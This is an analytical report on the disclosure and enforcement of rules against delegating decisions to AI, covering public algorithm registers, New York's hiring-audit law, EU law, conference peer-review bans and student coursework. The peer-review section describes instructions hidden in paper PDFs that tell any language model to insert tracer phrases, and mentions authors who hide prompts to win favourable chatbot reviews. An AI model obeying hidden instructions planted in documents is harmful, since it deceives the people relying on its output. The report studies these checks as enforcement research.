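The Netherlands opened its algorithm register after the childcare benefits scandal. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI, which gives a rare independent check on such a register. It counted 433 systems that the organisations were using or had used, and only 5% of them, about 22, were in the register (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024).

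This overstates the problem. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) notes that organisations didn't have to register every system, and many of the 433 were experiments or no longer in use. But DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that 120 were in regular use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register contained fewer than one in five of them. The auditors also relied on what organisations told them, so any system that nobody mentioned is missing from both counts.

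Dutch organisations assess the risk of their own systems. The Court of Audit's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, said this gives them an incentive to classify a system as minimal risk, because minimal-risk systems have to meet fewer requirements.

The register had grown to 675 entries by the start of 2025, according to the Dutch government, and later reached 1,000. But Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* reports that the data protection authority found that more than half of municipalities and more than three-quarters of the independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. The tax administration, which had run the childcare risk model, identified 84 algorithms with a significant impact on people and had published 35 entries when the Dutch government described its progress. The benefits office, which now pays childcare benefit, planned to finish its entries in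 2026.

Ministers have hesitated to make registration a legal duty. The Dutch government (2025) warned in a ministry note that this would slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and require an expensive system of supervision. That is probably true, but without supervision nobody can tell whether an organisation with no registered systems has any that it should have registered. The Dutch government said in August 2025 that ministries would register all high-risk AI systems by the end of the year.

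Canada connects disclosure to an explicit norm against delegation. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to new federal systems since 2020, a department answers a questionnaire about a system's likely effects and publishes the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels. A person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, while software may decide alone at the others. A citizen can therefore look up whether the norm applies to a particular system, which is impossible in most countries. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has the same incentive to report a low risk as Dutch organisations do. In November 2025 Canada also published a wider register of about 400 federal AI systems.

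American federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, with exceptions for intelligence and national security. The list for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, checked the earlier lists and found that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate information. Since 2025, agencies have had to identify uses in which the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. This comes close to requiring agencies to report which decisions they have delegated, but they again judge for themselves which uses qualify.

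The list describes types of use, not individual decisions. A scholar who read there that an agency's staff used ChatGPT to review documents would not have learned that officials had asked it about her humanities grant.

New York City's government also relies on what its agencies report. In August 2026, City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* described a follow-up audit by the state comptroller, who had recommended better oversight three years earlier. The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, although its latest annual report listed a record number. We can't tell from the total alone whether agencies were using more AI or reporting it more honestly.

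### Full compliance in Australia, on paper

Since February 2025, most Australian federal agencies have had to publish a statement explaining how they use AI. Six months later, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tried to find these statements the way an interested member of the public might. They eventually collected 110, including some from bodies that had published voluntarily.

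The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, had not published a list of the bodies that had to comply. It later gave the researchers a list of 92 bodies, all of which it regarded as compliant. One had closed in 2014, and the researchers could find neither a website nor a statement for it. They also found 23 unlisted bodies that had statements, and another 30 that seemed to have none but that the policy might cover. These 30 included the National Disability Insurance Agency, which decides how much support disabled people receive. According to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), the Digital Transformation Agency considers the 30 outside the policy. If the policy did cover them, compliance would fall from 100% to about 75%.

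Many of the statements contained little information. The Treasury wrote that its AI neither deals directly with the public nor significantly affects people "without human intervention". This could mean that AI has no significant effect on the public, or that it has one but a person intervenes each time. If a person intervenes, the reader still can't tell whether that person studies the case. Of the 110 statements, 19 repeated or paraphrased this wording, which comes from the official standard. Another 14 did not address human oversight, and half of those came from bodies that use AI.

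Some bodies were more open. IP Australia, which registers patents and trade marks, disclosed that one of its tools checks trade marks without human involvement. Weatherall and colleagues found specific examples like this the most useful part of the statements. However, the policy sets no consequences for a body that publishes a vague statement or none, and the researchers doubt a court would enforce it. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires many agencies and companies to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies.

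### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, combines all three kinds of disclosure for private employers. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by sex and race. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tools.

The audit tests for bias, so it wouldn't show whether a recruiter had read an application. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers rent the software from another company, so they may not be able to give an auditor access.

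The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Employers using identical software can therefore have different duties to disclose it, depending on how much their recruiters defer to it. An employer has to disclose the tool only after admitting that it has largely delegated its hiring decisions.

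*Null Compliance* (2024) reports how employers responded. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a determined applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

These figures don't show that any employer broke the law, although they look bad. An employer that published no audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its recruiters didn't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. It might also have had an audit done without publishing the result, or have sent its notices by email. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

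The researchers use "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. Suppose 5 employers in 100 publish an audit. If the law covers only those five, they are all complying, but if it covers 50, then 45 of them are breaking it. Checking more employers' websites would give a more precise estimate of the share that publish audits, but it wouldn't show how many employers the law covers.

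The published audits may also be unusually favourable. They contained 386 impact ratios, which compare a tool's selection rate for one group with its highest rate for any group. Only nine were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators usually start to suspect discrimination. But in a companion study, auditors said many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Such clients might reasonably fear that a bad result would be used against them in a federal lawsuit costing far more than the city's fine.

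There was some evidence that the law changed behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for New York City jobs to comply.

In December 2025, the New York state comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The city's consumer department had reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had published online and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real, the department had caught only about 6% of the violations, so public disclosure is of little use if the enforcer doesn't check carefully.

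The department otherwise relied on complaints. When the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Few applicants are likely to call anyway, because those who received no notice have little reason to think software rejected them. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and asking some employers to demonstrate their tools.

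### The right to be told in Europe

European Union law gives more rights to the person affected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. It must tell people about such decisions when it collects their data. Under Article 15, anyone can ask whether an organisation makes such decisions about them and is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. Regulators can fine a company that violates these rights up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

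Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation can argue that it doesn't apply when a person makes the final decision, and that the organisation therefore need not mention the software. European regulators say that token human involvement isn't enough to avoid Article 22, but the applicant may never learn enough to challenge the organisation's argument.

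A case about the German credit agency SCHUFA narrowed this gap. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor credit score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained its method only in general terms and called the details a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was making an automated decision when it produced a credit score, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. The Court of Justice worried that otherwise the applicant would be unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give her one because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not give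 her one because it had not seen how the score was calculated.

The judgment's test is what determines the outcome, not who signs the letter, which is close to this report's definition of AI delegation. The ruling should make it harder for organisations to avoid disclosure through nominal human review. But someone still has to show how strongly the bank relies on the score, and the bank holds the records needed to do so.

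In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company actually used their data. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. So an applicant's question can lead an official to examine records that the applicant can't see.

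The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or public benefits, to list them in an EU database. Public authorities must also register the high-risk systems they use, although the public can't see entries for policing, migration and border control. Private companies that only use a system don't have to register it, so a job applicant could look up a hiring tool without finding out which employers use it.

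Instead, the employer has to tell her that it is using the tool on her. This duty applies even if the tool only helps a person decide, so the employer can't avoid it by adding a recruiter who approves every recommendation. She can also ask for an explanation of the tool's role in a decision that seriously affects her. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing health insurance but doesn't mention insurance claims, so it may not cover software like PXDX.

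These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

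### What silence can prove

A register contains only what organisations declare. An agency that wants to delegate decisions secretly can leave its software out, or list it as a tool that advises caseworkers. Enforcement may then mainly affect organisations that disclose honestly. In New York, the city checked published audits for mistakes, so employers that had published nothing avoided that check.

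Staying silent can also cost an employer less than disclosing. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. If it fined one in a hundred silent employers that yearly maximum, the average across all of them would be about $5,500 a year. An employer that expects a published audit to provoke a discrimination lawsuit would probably rather risk the fine.

The best argument for a duty to declare automated decision tools is that it makes a violation easier to prove from a leak. Without that duty, a leaked screenshot shows only that a company has some software, and the company can reply that its staff make every decision. The public has known about nH Predict since March 2023, but no court has yet decided whether it replaced UnitedHealth's physicians. If the law had required insurers to declare such tools, the regulator would only have had to show that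 UnitedHealth used nH Predict without declaring it, rather than how carefully its physicians had read each file.

Suppose an undeclared system has a 10% chance of leaking each year, and that after a leak, a regulator could prove delegation in one case out of five. With a fine of $10 million, the company's expected loss from delegating is $200,000 a year. If failing to declare the system carries the same fine, the expected loss rises to $1 million, because every leak now proves an offence.

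The fine could also cover every year in which the company failed to declare the system. If the secret doesn't leak this year, it may leak later, and the company would then have to pay for this year too. With a 10% chance of a leak each year, a discount factor of 0.9 and a fine of $10 million for each undeclared year, one more year of secrecy costs the company an expected 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) × $10 million, or about $5.3 million. A duty to declare can therefore deter secrecy even when leaks are rare, as long as the evidence survives.

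This requires a serious penalty, which the British and Australian policies lack, and a clear rule about what to declare. Under Local Law 144, an employer caught with an undeclared tool can say that its recruiters didn't give the score much weight. *Null Compliance* recommends that such a law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the tool. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 instead requires a supplier that considers its hiring software exempt from the high-risk rules to register that judgment. This would at least let a regulator see which suppliers had claimed an exemption, but the European Commission later proposed dropping the registration requirement.

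A government could require a statement from every organisation, even those with nothing to report. In Australia, 14 of the 110 bodies declared that they used no AI. If the government also published the names of all the bodies that had to make a statement, anyone could see which ones were missing, without a leak. An agency with secret software would then have to lie, and the official asked to sign the statement might refuse.

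But an organisation can't disclose AI use it doesn't know about. If a caseworker secretly asks a chatbot how to decide her cases, her agency may honestly report that it uses no AI for decisions. Agencies could at least disclose which tools they allow. For example, Australia's Department of Finance permits staff to use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while the Trade and Investment Commission has approved only Copilot. The public would still not know how staff use those tools.

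A truthful declaration can also leave the breach hidden. Suppose a hospital registers its software as an aid for doctors and tells every patient about it. It has fulfilled both duties, even if the doctors accept every recommendation without opening the patient's file. A leak revealing that the hospital uses the software would not prove a breach, since the hospital has already disclosed this. Somebody would have to inspect how the doctors work to find out whether they still make the decisions.

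## Peer review: one ban, three measurements of how often it is broken

Registers cannot list chatbots that people consult in secret, and most employers can only guess how many of their staff break rules against using them. The machine-learning conference ICML has better figures. In 2026 it banned most of its peer reviewers from using language models, checked their reviews with a hidden test, and later surveyed them anonymously about what they had done.

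Peer reviewers read submitted papers and recommend which to accept, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, oversees the reviews of each paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, when the conference had 17,886 reviewers. Many were "reciprocal reviewers", who had to review other people's papers in return for submitting their own.

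### Who was under the ban

ICML had two policies for reviewers. The conservative one banned language models, except those built into ordinary tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive one allowed reviewers to use them for help with understanding a paper or polishing a review. Authors required the ban for 29% of papers, which obliged them to accept it when they reviewed. Of the reviewers ICML asked, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and 50% would accept either.

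ICML then gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers, and about 63% got the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' own account (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), reports that nobody who got the ban had strongly preferred the permissive policy. The ban should have been fairly easy to follow, since it applied mostly to people who had said they could accept it.

### A check with almost no false alarms

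For each paper, ICML drew two phrases at random from a list of about 170,000. It hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. Software then searched the finished reviews for them. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2025). Its main advantage is that it needs no assumptions about how people write, whereas software that judges style can wrongly flag someone who happens to write like a chatbot. ICML chose its phrases at random, so it could calculate how likely a review was to contain them by coincidence. It put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000, or about two in a billion for each of the roughly 53,000 reviews. The false-alarm rate p is then practically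 zero, and the condition for compliance returns to its simplest form, g ≤ qL.

In March 2026 ICML announced that the check had flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of the flagged reviewers were the reciprocal reviewers for those papers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration. ICML also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the check had flagged more than half of their reviews. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows it to give offenders' names to other conferences and journals that ask for them.

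ICML knew which reviewers had broken the rule, but the penalty also affected their co-authors, who lost the paper too. The conference had 76,159 authors for 24,661 papers, an average of at least three authors per paper.

A flag proves only that the reviewer used a model at some point while writing the review. That was enough to break the ban, and Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. They also acknowledge that the check was easy to circumvent, was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and may have caught only the most careless cases. Models sometimes failed to follow the instruction, though in tests shortly before the submission deadline most followed it over 80% of the time. And because the check detects copied text, it can miss a reviewer who took only an opinion from a model, which is the main thing a norm against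 delegation is meant to prevent.

### Three answers to the same question

Kim and colleagues, some of whom organised the conference, measured compliance in two other ways. They ran an anonymous survey in July 2026, and they checked samples of reviews with Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

| Measurement | What it counts | Result under the ban |
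|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | About 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admitted using a model | 22.5% of 732 reviewers |
| Pangram | Reviews not classed as human-written | About half of the sampled reviews |

Even among reviewers who had asked for the ban, Pangram classed only 59% of reviews as human-written.

The estimates from the survey and Pangram are hard to reconcile. If about a quarter of reviewers used a model, they could have produced half of the reviews only if each wrote nearly three times as many as each of the other reviewers. Either the survey missed many reviewers who used a model, or Pangram wrongly flagged many others.

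The results for the permissive policy suggest that the survey is the bigger problem. Under that policy, 91.5% of reviewers said they had used a model, but Pangram found signs of AI in only about 63% of reviews. Pangram therefore found less AI use than reviewers admitted where it was allowed, but more than they admitted where it was banned. The most likely explanation is that many people who broke the ban skipped the survey or lied in it. Only about 7% of reviewers took part, and 41% of those who answered a question about awards had won ICML's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Correcting for the awards raises the survey's figure for the ban only to 23.3%, but dishonest answers cannot be corrected for in this way.

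Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They tested Pangram on human-written reviews from 2017 or earlier, years before ChatGPT's release, and it classed none of them as AI-generated or mixed. When a model had polished the wording of such reviews, Pangram still classed 74.7% of them as human-written. If it performed the same way at ICML, it would have missed many minor breaches and wrongly flagged hardly any reviews. But Pangram may have been trained on these old reviews, and people who read a lot of AI text may have begun to write like it, so half is still a rough estimate.

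### The share caught, and the penalty it requires

Judging by the survey, ICML caught roughly one in six of the reviewers who broke the ban. About 63% of the 17,886 reviewers, or 11,300, were under the ban. The survey excluded the 506 whom ICML had caught, which leaves about 10,800. If 22.5% of these used a model, about 2,430 went undetected, so ICML caught 506 of about 2,940. This assumes that people who ignored the survey behaved like those who answered, and that everybody told the truth. If those who ignored it used models more often, or if some who answered hid their use, the real share is lower.

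Pangram gives an estimate by review. If half of the 53,000 reviews under the ban involved a model, there were 26,500 breaches, and the hidden phrases exposed 795 of them, or 3%.

At one in six, the penalty has to be worth at least 6 times the gain from breaking the rule, and at 3%, at least 33 times. The two results are closer than they look, because the first applies to a reviewer's total gain over the conference and the second only to the gain from a single review. Suppose a model saves three hours on each review and a reviewer has five to write. The survey then implies a penalty worth at least 6 × 15 = 90 hours of her time, and Pangram implies at least 33 × 3, or about 100 hours.

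Losing a paper may well be as bad as losing 100 hours of work. ICML accepted about 27% of submissions, so someone with a typical paper loses a 27% chance of acceptance. That chance is worth 100 hours to her if she values an acceptance at about 375 hours, or nine weeks of work. Many researchers probably do, since a paper can take months and publication at ICML helps a career. Someone with a weak paper, or none, has much less to lose.

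Even if the penalty was large enough for many reviewers, so many may have broken the rule because they expected almost no chance of being caught. Word of the hidden instructions spread during the review period, but ICML announced the rejections only after the reviews were in. The announcement should make reviewers at the next conference more cautious, but it also makes the same check less useful. Several survey respondents called the check "already obsolete".

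### What the ban changed

In an experiment, ICML randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. All of them would accept either policy, and all their papers allowed the permissive one. In a sample of their reviews, Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. By Pangram's measure, the ban therefore reduced the share of reviews involving AI from about 65% to 52%, or by a fifth.

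The choice of policy made almost no difference to the verdicts. On 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale. In a second experiment, ICML took the papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy and put a random tenth of them under the ban. It accepted 27.0% of that tenth and 26.5% of the rest. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, perhaps partly because of their length. The comparison between reviewers found no difference in review quality.

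The experiment is too weak to show that breaking the ban does no harm. The ban changed only about 13 in every 100 reviews from AI-assisted to human-written. If a model's help raised the score of each affected review by half a point, the average would rise by only about 0.06, which is within the experiment's margin of error. Reviewers' choices could also differ even when acceptance rates match, since two groups may each accept 27% of papers without accepting the same ones.

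Average scores and acceptance rates were practically the same whether or not reviewers were allowed to use a model, so breaches would also be hard to detect from these outcomes.

### Why reviewers kept or broke the rules

Reviewers who admitted to doubtful uses mostly blamed their workload, a lack of time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Models were tempting to use, since 76% of the reviewers who used one said it had saved them time. One in eight said it had slowed them down.

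Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used a model, 61.7% cited the policy. Many also gave other reasons. About 22% wanted to keep their own judgment and responsibility, a similar share distrusted the models, and 12% thought they didn't need one. Another 12% objected to AI reviewing no matter how good it became. One of them said that "peer review is the responsibility of peers, and not machines".

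Many reviewers cited the policy, which suggests that a rule can restrain people even when few offenders are caught. But the survey can't separate respect for the rule from fear of the check, because reviewers could have known about both.

The permissive policy is closer to a pure norm against AI delegation, since it let reviewers use AI for help and reserved only the judgment for people. Of 425 reviewers under it, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. For example, 24% had used a model to brainstorm criticisms or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The policy neither allowed nor forbade asking a model to check technical correctness, which 41% had done.

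This rate of admitted breaches is higher than under the ban, although the rule demanded less. The two groups differ, because reviewers who like using models tended to choose the permissive policy. But it is also easy for a reviewer who already has the paper open in a chatbot to ask what is wrong with it. Some respondents preferred a total ban because they thought any permitted use would gradually expand. Others wanted to lift restrictions that nobody can enforce, arguing that these mainly "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

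ICML's check flagged about 2.9% of the 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy, twice the rate under the ban. ICML punished nobody for these reviews. The reviewers were allowed to give the paper to a model, so the phrases could have come from permitted polishing.

### Why "polishing only" is harder to enforce than a ban

Many conferences and journals let reviewers use a model to improve their wording but not to supply the content. Saha and colleagues tested whether software could enforce such a rule. They took 3,499 old human-written reviews and had language models produce several kinds of variant. In some, the model only polished a person's review. In others, it expanded a person's main points into a full review or wrote everything from the paper alone. They tried five detectors on the full collection of 50,156 reviews.

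On the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts, Pangram detected 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews, and GPTZero, another commercial detector, detected 95.8%. But they also misclassified 3.1% and 3.4%, respectively, of the reviews that AI had only polished, which a polishing-only rule permits. The best freely available detector found only about 70% of the fully AI-generated reviews and misclassified 4.6% of the polished ones.

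Even a 3% error rate would produce many false accusations at a large conference, which receives about 75,000 reviews. If reviewers polish half of them with a model, Pangram would wrongly class about 1,160 as AI-generated. If models wrote another 1% entirely, it would catch about 740 of those. Most of the accused would then have followed the rule. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) makes the same argument about detectors in general. The argument depends on breaches being rare, which the ICML survey gives some reason to doubt. If models wrote 10% of the reviews, only about one accusation in seven would be false, but there would still be about 1,160 false accusations.

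Such a detector could deter people very well, because delegating a whole review would raise the chance of being accused by about 95 percentage points. A polishing-only rule still fails, because no conference could defend rejecting the papers of a thousand people who had done nothing wrong.

A total ban avoids most of these false accusations. Any AI text is then a breach, so it doesn't matter that the detector can't tell polishing from ghostwriting. Pangram's developer puts its error rate on human writing at about 1 in 10,000, which would mean roughly 8 false accusations in 75,000 reviews. GPTZero misclassified 1% of the human-written reviews in the test, which would mean about 750. The main mistake under a ban is missing breaches, since Pangram would class most polished reviews as human-written. A total ban is also easier to enforce when reviewers disguise AI text. When Saha and colleagues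 ran AI-generated reviews through software that makes them sound human, Pangram classed fewer than half as fully AI-generated but still found some AI involvement in 92.8%.

All these detectors estimate who wrote the words, but a norm against delegation is about who made the judgment. When a model expanded a person's own points into a review, Pangram classed the result as AI-generated 92.6% of the time, even though the assessment was human. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia compare two reviewers. One writes her own assessment and has a model correct the English, while the other pastes a confidential paper into a public chatbot but writes every word of the review himself. Most conferences' rules allow the first and prohibit the second, yet a detector would be more likely to flag the first.

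### The disputed 21%

In late 2025 Pangram's developer claimed that AI had fully generated 21% of the 76,139 reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), or about 16,000.

Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes many reviews to which people contributed. Careful polishing can't explain the figure, because even if every reviewer had carefully polished their text with a model, a 3% error rate would produce only about 2,300 cases. But Pangram also classed as AI-generated about 20% of the reviews to which a model had added content while polishing, and over 90% of those a model had expanded from notes. The 21% may therefore be a fair estimate of heavy AI involvement but a poor one of how many reviewers let a model judge the paper.

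ICLR's screening of reviews doesn't measure breaches either. According to ICLR (2026), reviewers could use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The conference ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. It asked them to treat a flag as one sign of low quality, much like a very short review, and said it would remove people who repeatedly wrote poor reviews from the pool. A false alarm therefore does little harm to a reviewer, but the policy also does little to deter careless reviewers whose models write well.

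ICLR was much stricter with authors who cited papers that don't exist. Its software made many mistakes here too, such as flagging real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. But at least three people checked each case before ICLR rejected a submission. This was possible because anyone can search for a cited paper, whereas rereading a review can't establish that a model wrote it.

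Researchers can also estimate the total amount of AI text without trying to identify who used it. Saha and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Liang and colleagues analyzed the language of all the reviews together. They estimated that AI had changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences beyond simple edits. In their own data, Saha and colleagues measured how closely reviews resembled ones that a model had written for the same paper. The average resemblance rose steadily with the amount of AI help, but many polished reviews scored the same as fully generated ones. Such methods can show a conference that it has a problem, but they give no individual reviewer a reason to stop because they don't identify who used AI.

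### Objections to hidden prompts

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes the reaction. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, objected that setting such traps presumes bad faith and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, thought reviewers were getting too much of the blame for peer review's problems. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's check, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of careless AI reviews.

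The hidden prompts also put innocent authors at risk, because reviewers may think the authors planted them. Some authors have put hidden instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from chatbots, and ICML may reject all submissions from an author who does this. Auer noticed a prompt in a NeurIPS paper, assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection only after finding a prompt in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss them online. NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who reported the prompts not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who doesn't report one may give the paper a low score.

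NeurIPS may also have less protection against false alarms than ICML had. ICML's guarantee came from drawing a rare pair of phrases separately for each paper. At NeurIPS, Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and a person might easily write the phrases that The Transmitter quotes. If NeurIPS used common phrases throughout, its error rate would depend on how often people write them unprompted. The organisers declined to discuss the details because doing so would make the check less effective, so reviewers could not judge the risk.

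NeurIPS also used Pangram to check submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It found signs of AI throughout 273 of the 969 submissions, and rejected 178 papers for substantial AI use. Saha and colleagues note that their 3% error rate doesn't carry over to papers, because a review is short enough for Pangram to judge as a single passage, while a paper contains many. If errors in different passages were independent, Pangram would be very unlikely to misjudge most of a paper that a model had only polished. But an author's style may cause the same error throughout.

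Many respondents to the ICML survey wanted conferences to provide a language model and log what reviewers ask it. Conferences could then see whether a reviewer had asked for an explanation or a verdict, which neither Pangram nor a hidden phrase can reveal. But as Kim and colleagues note, reviewers could still use a different model. NeurIPS is already testing a similar approach with volunteers, who are randomly assigned to review without AI, with free use of a model, or with more structured help.

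## Student coursework: from catching AI use to supervising the work

Many universities forbid students to let AI write their essays and assignments. This slightly stretches the idea of a norm against delegating decisions to AI, because a student writing an essay isn't deciding anything for anyone else. But a degree is supposed to show that the student, not a chatbot, worked out what to argue and how to support it.

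A coursework ban is harder to enforce than ICML's ban on reviewers. ICML had about 18,000 reviewers, while Britain alone has well over a million students, each of whom personally gains time or better marks by delegating. ICML could hide phrases in a long PDF, but a student can avoid any hidden in an essay question by retyping it, so the essay itself is often the only evidence. The penalty can also be much heavier than a rejected paper. According to The Tab's *UCL and Imperial among four Russell Group universities to expel students* (2026), four of the 24 leading British universities in the Russell Group have expelled students for using AI.

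### AI-written answers in a real exam

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading tested how much AI-written work their own markers would miss (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). Without the markers' knowledge, they entered 63 submissions written by GPT-4 in the exams of five psychology modules, alongside 1,134 from real students. Students took these exams at home, with two and a half hours for short answers or eight hours for an essay, and the rules forbade AI. The researchers gave GPT-4 the questions with a standard prompt and submitted its answers almost unedited from 33 invented student accounts.

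The markers flagged four of the 63 submissions, so they missed 94%. They mentioned AI in only two of those four, and flagged none of the 17 essays. The AI submissions they missed scored on average just over five percentage points more than the students' work, or about half the width of a British degree class. Only 16% of students' submissions beat the typical AI submission. The exception was a final-year module where GPT-4 did worse than most students but had only three submissions.

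The study covered one department in ChatGPT's early days, and its markers had no detection software built into their marking system. Some of the real students may also have used AI, which would make the comparison of grades less reliable. But unedited AI text should be the easiest kind to catch, and models have improved a great deal since. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), people who chatted briefly with a person and a suitably prompted model did no better than chance at telling them apart. A short chat differs from an essay, but the result gives no reason to think that markers have become better at spotting AI. Software now does much better than Reading's markers at spotting fully generated text, as the tests on peer reviews found, but it still has trouble telling whether AI wrote a text or only polished it.

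### Many users, few proven cases

Almost all British students now use AI for assessed work. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, surveys undergraduates every year, and the share who used it rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025, according to Freeman (2025), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*. In the latest survey, a poll of 1,054 students in December 2025, it reached 94%. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, also report what students use it for and which uses they consider acceptable:

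| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Structuring their thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text and editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Including AI-generated text directly | 12% | 15% |

Universities punish very few students for AI cheating. The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025) counted almost 7,000 proven cases at British universities in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students. For 2024–25, The Tab reported 2,053 penalties among 350,000 Russell Group students, or about 5.9 per 1,000.

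Most of the uses in the table, such as asking a chatbot to explain a theory, break no rule at many universities, so the ratio of the two figures, one in 160, isn't the share of cheats who get caught. Edinburgh, for example, lets students use AI to brainstorm, check their grammar or summarise information, but forbids them to submit AI text without acknowledging it or to use AI to translate their work into English, according to The Tab's *Huge surge in AI misconduct cases recorded at Edinburgh University* (2026).

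Using only the 12% who included AI text directly would give a ratio of about one in 20, which is closer to a detection rate but still not one. Some of these students may have acknowledged the text, or had a lecturer who asked them to use AI. The survey also asked what students had ever done, while the penalties cover a single year and a different group of universities. And the 12% leaves out students who edited the text first, many of whom may have broken a rule. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,027 students in the summer of 2025, one in seven admitted submitting work that AI had partly or entirely produced, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025). Work that AI "partly" produced could again include permitted help.

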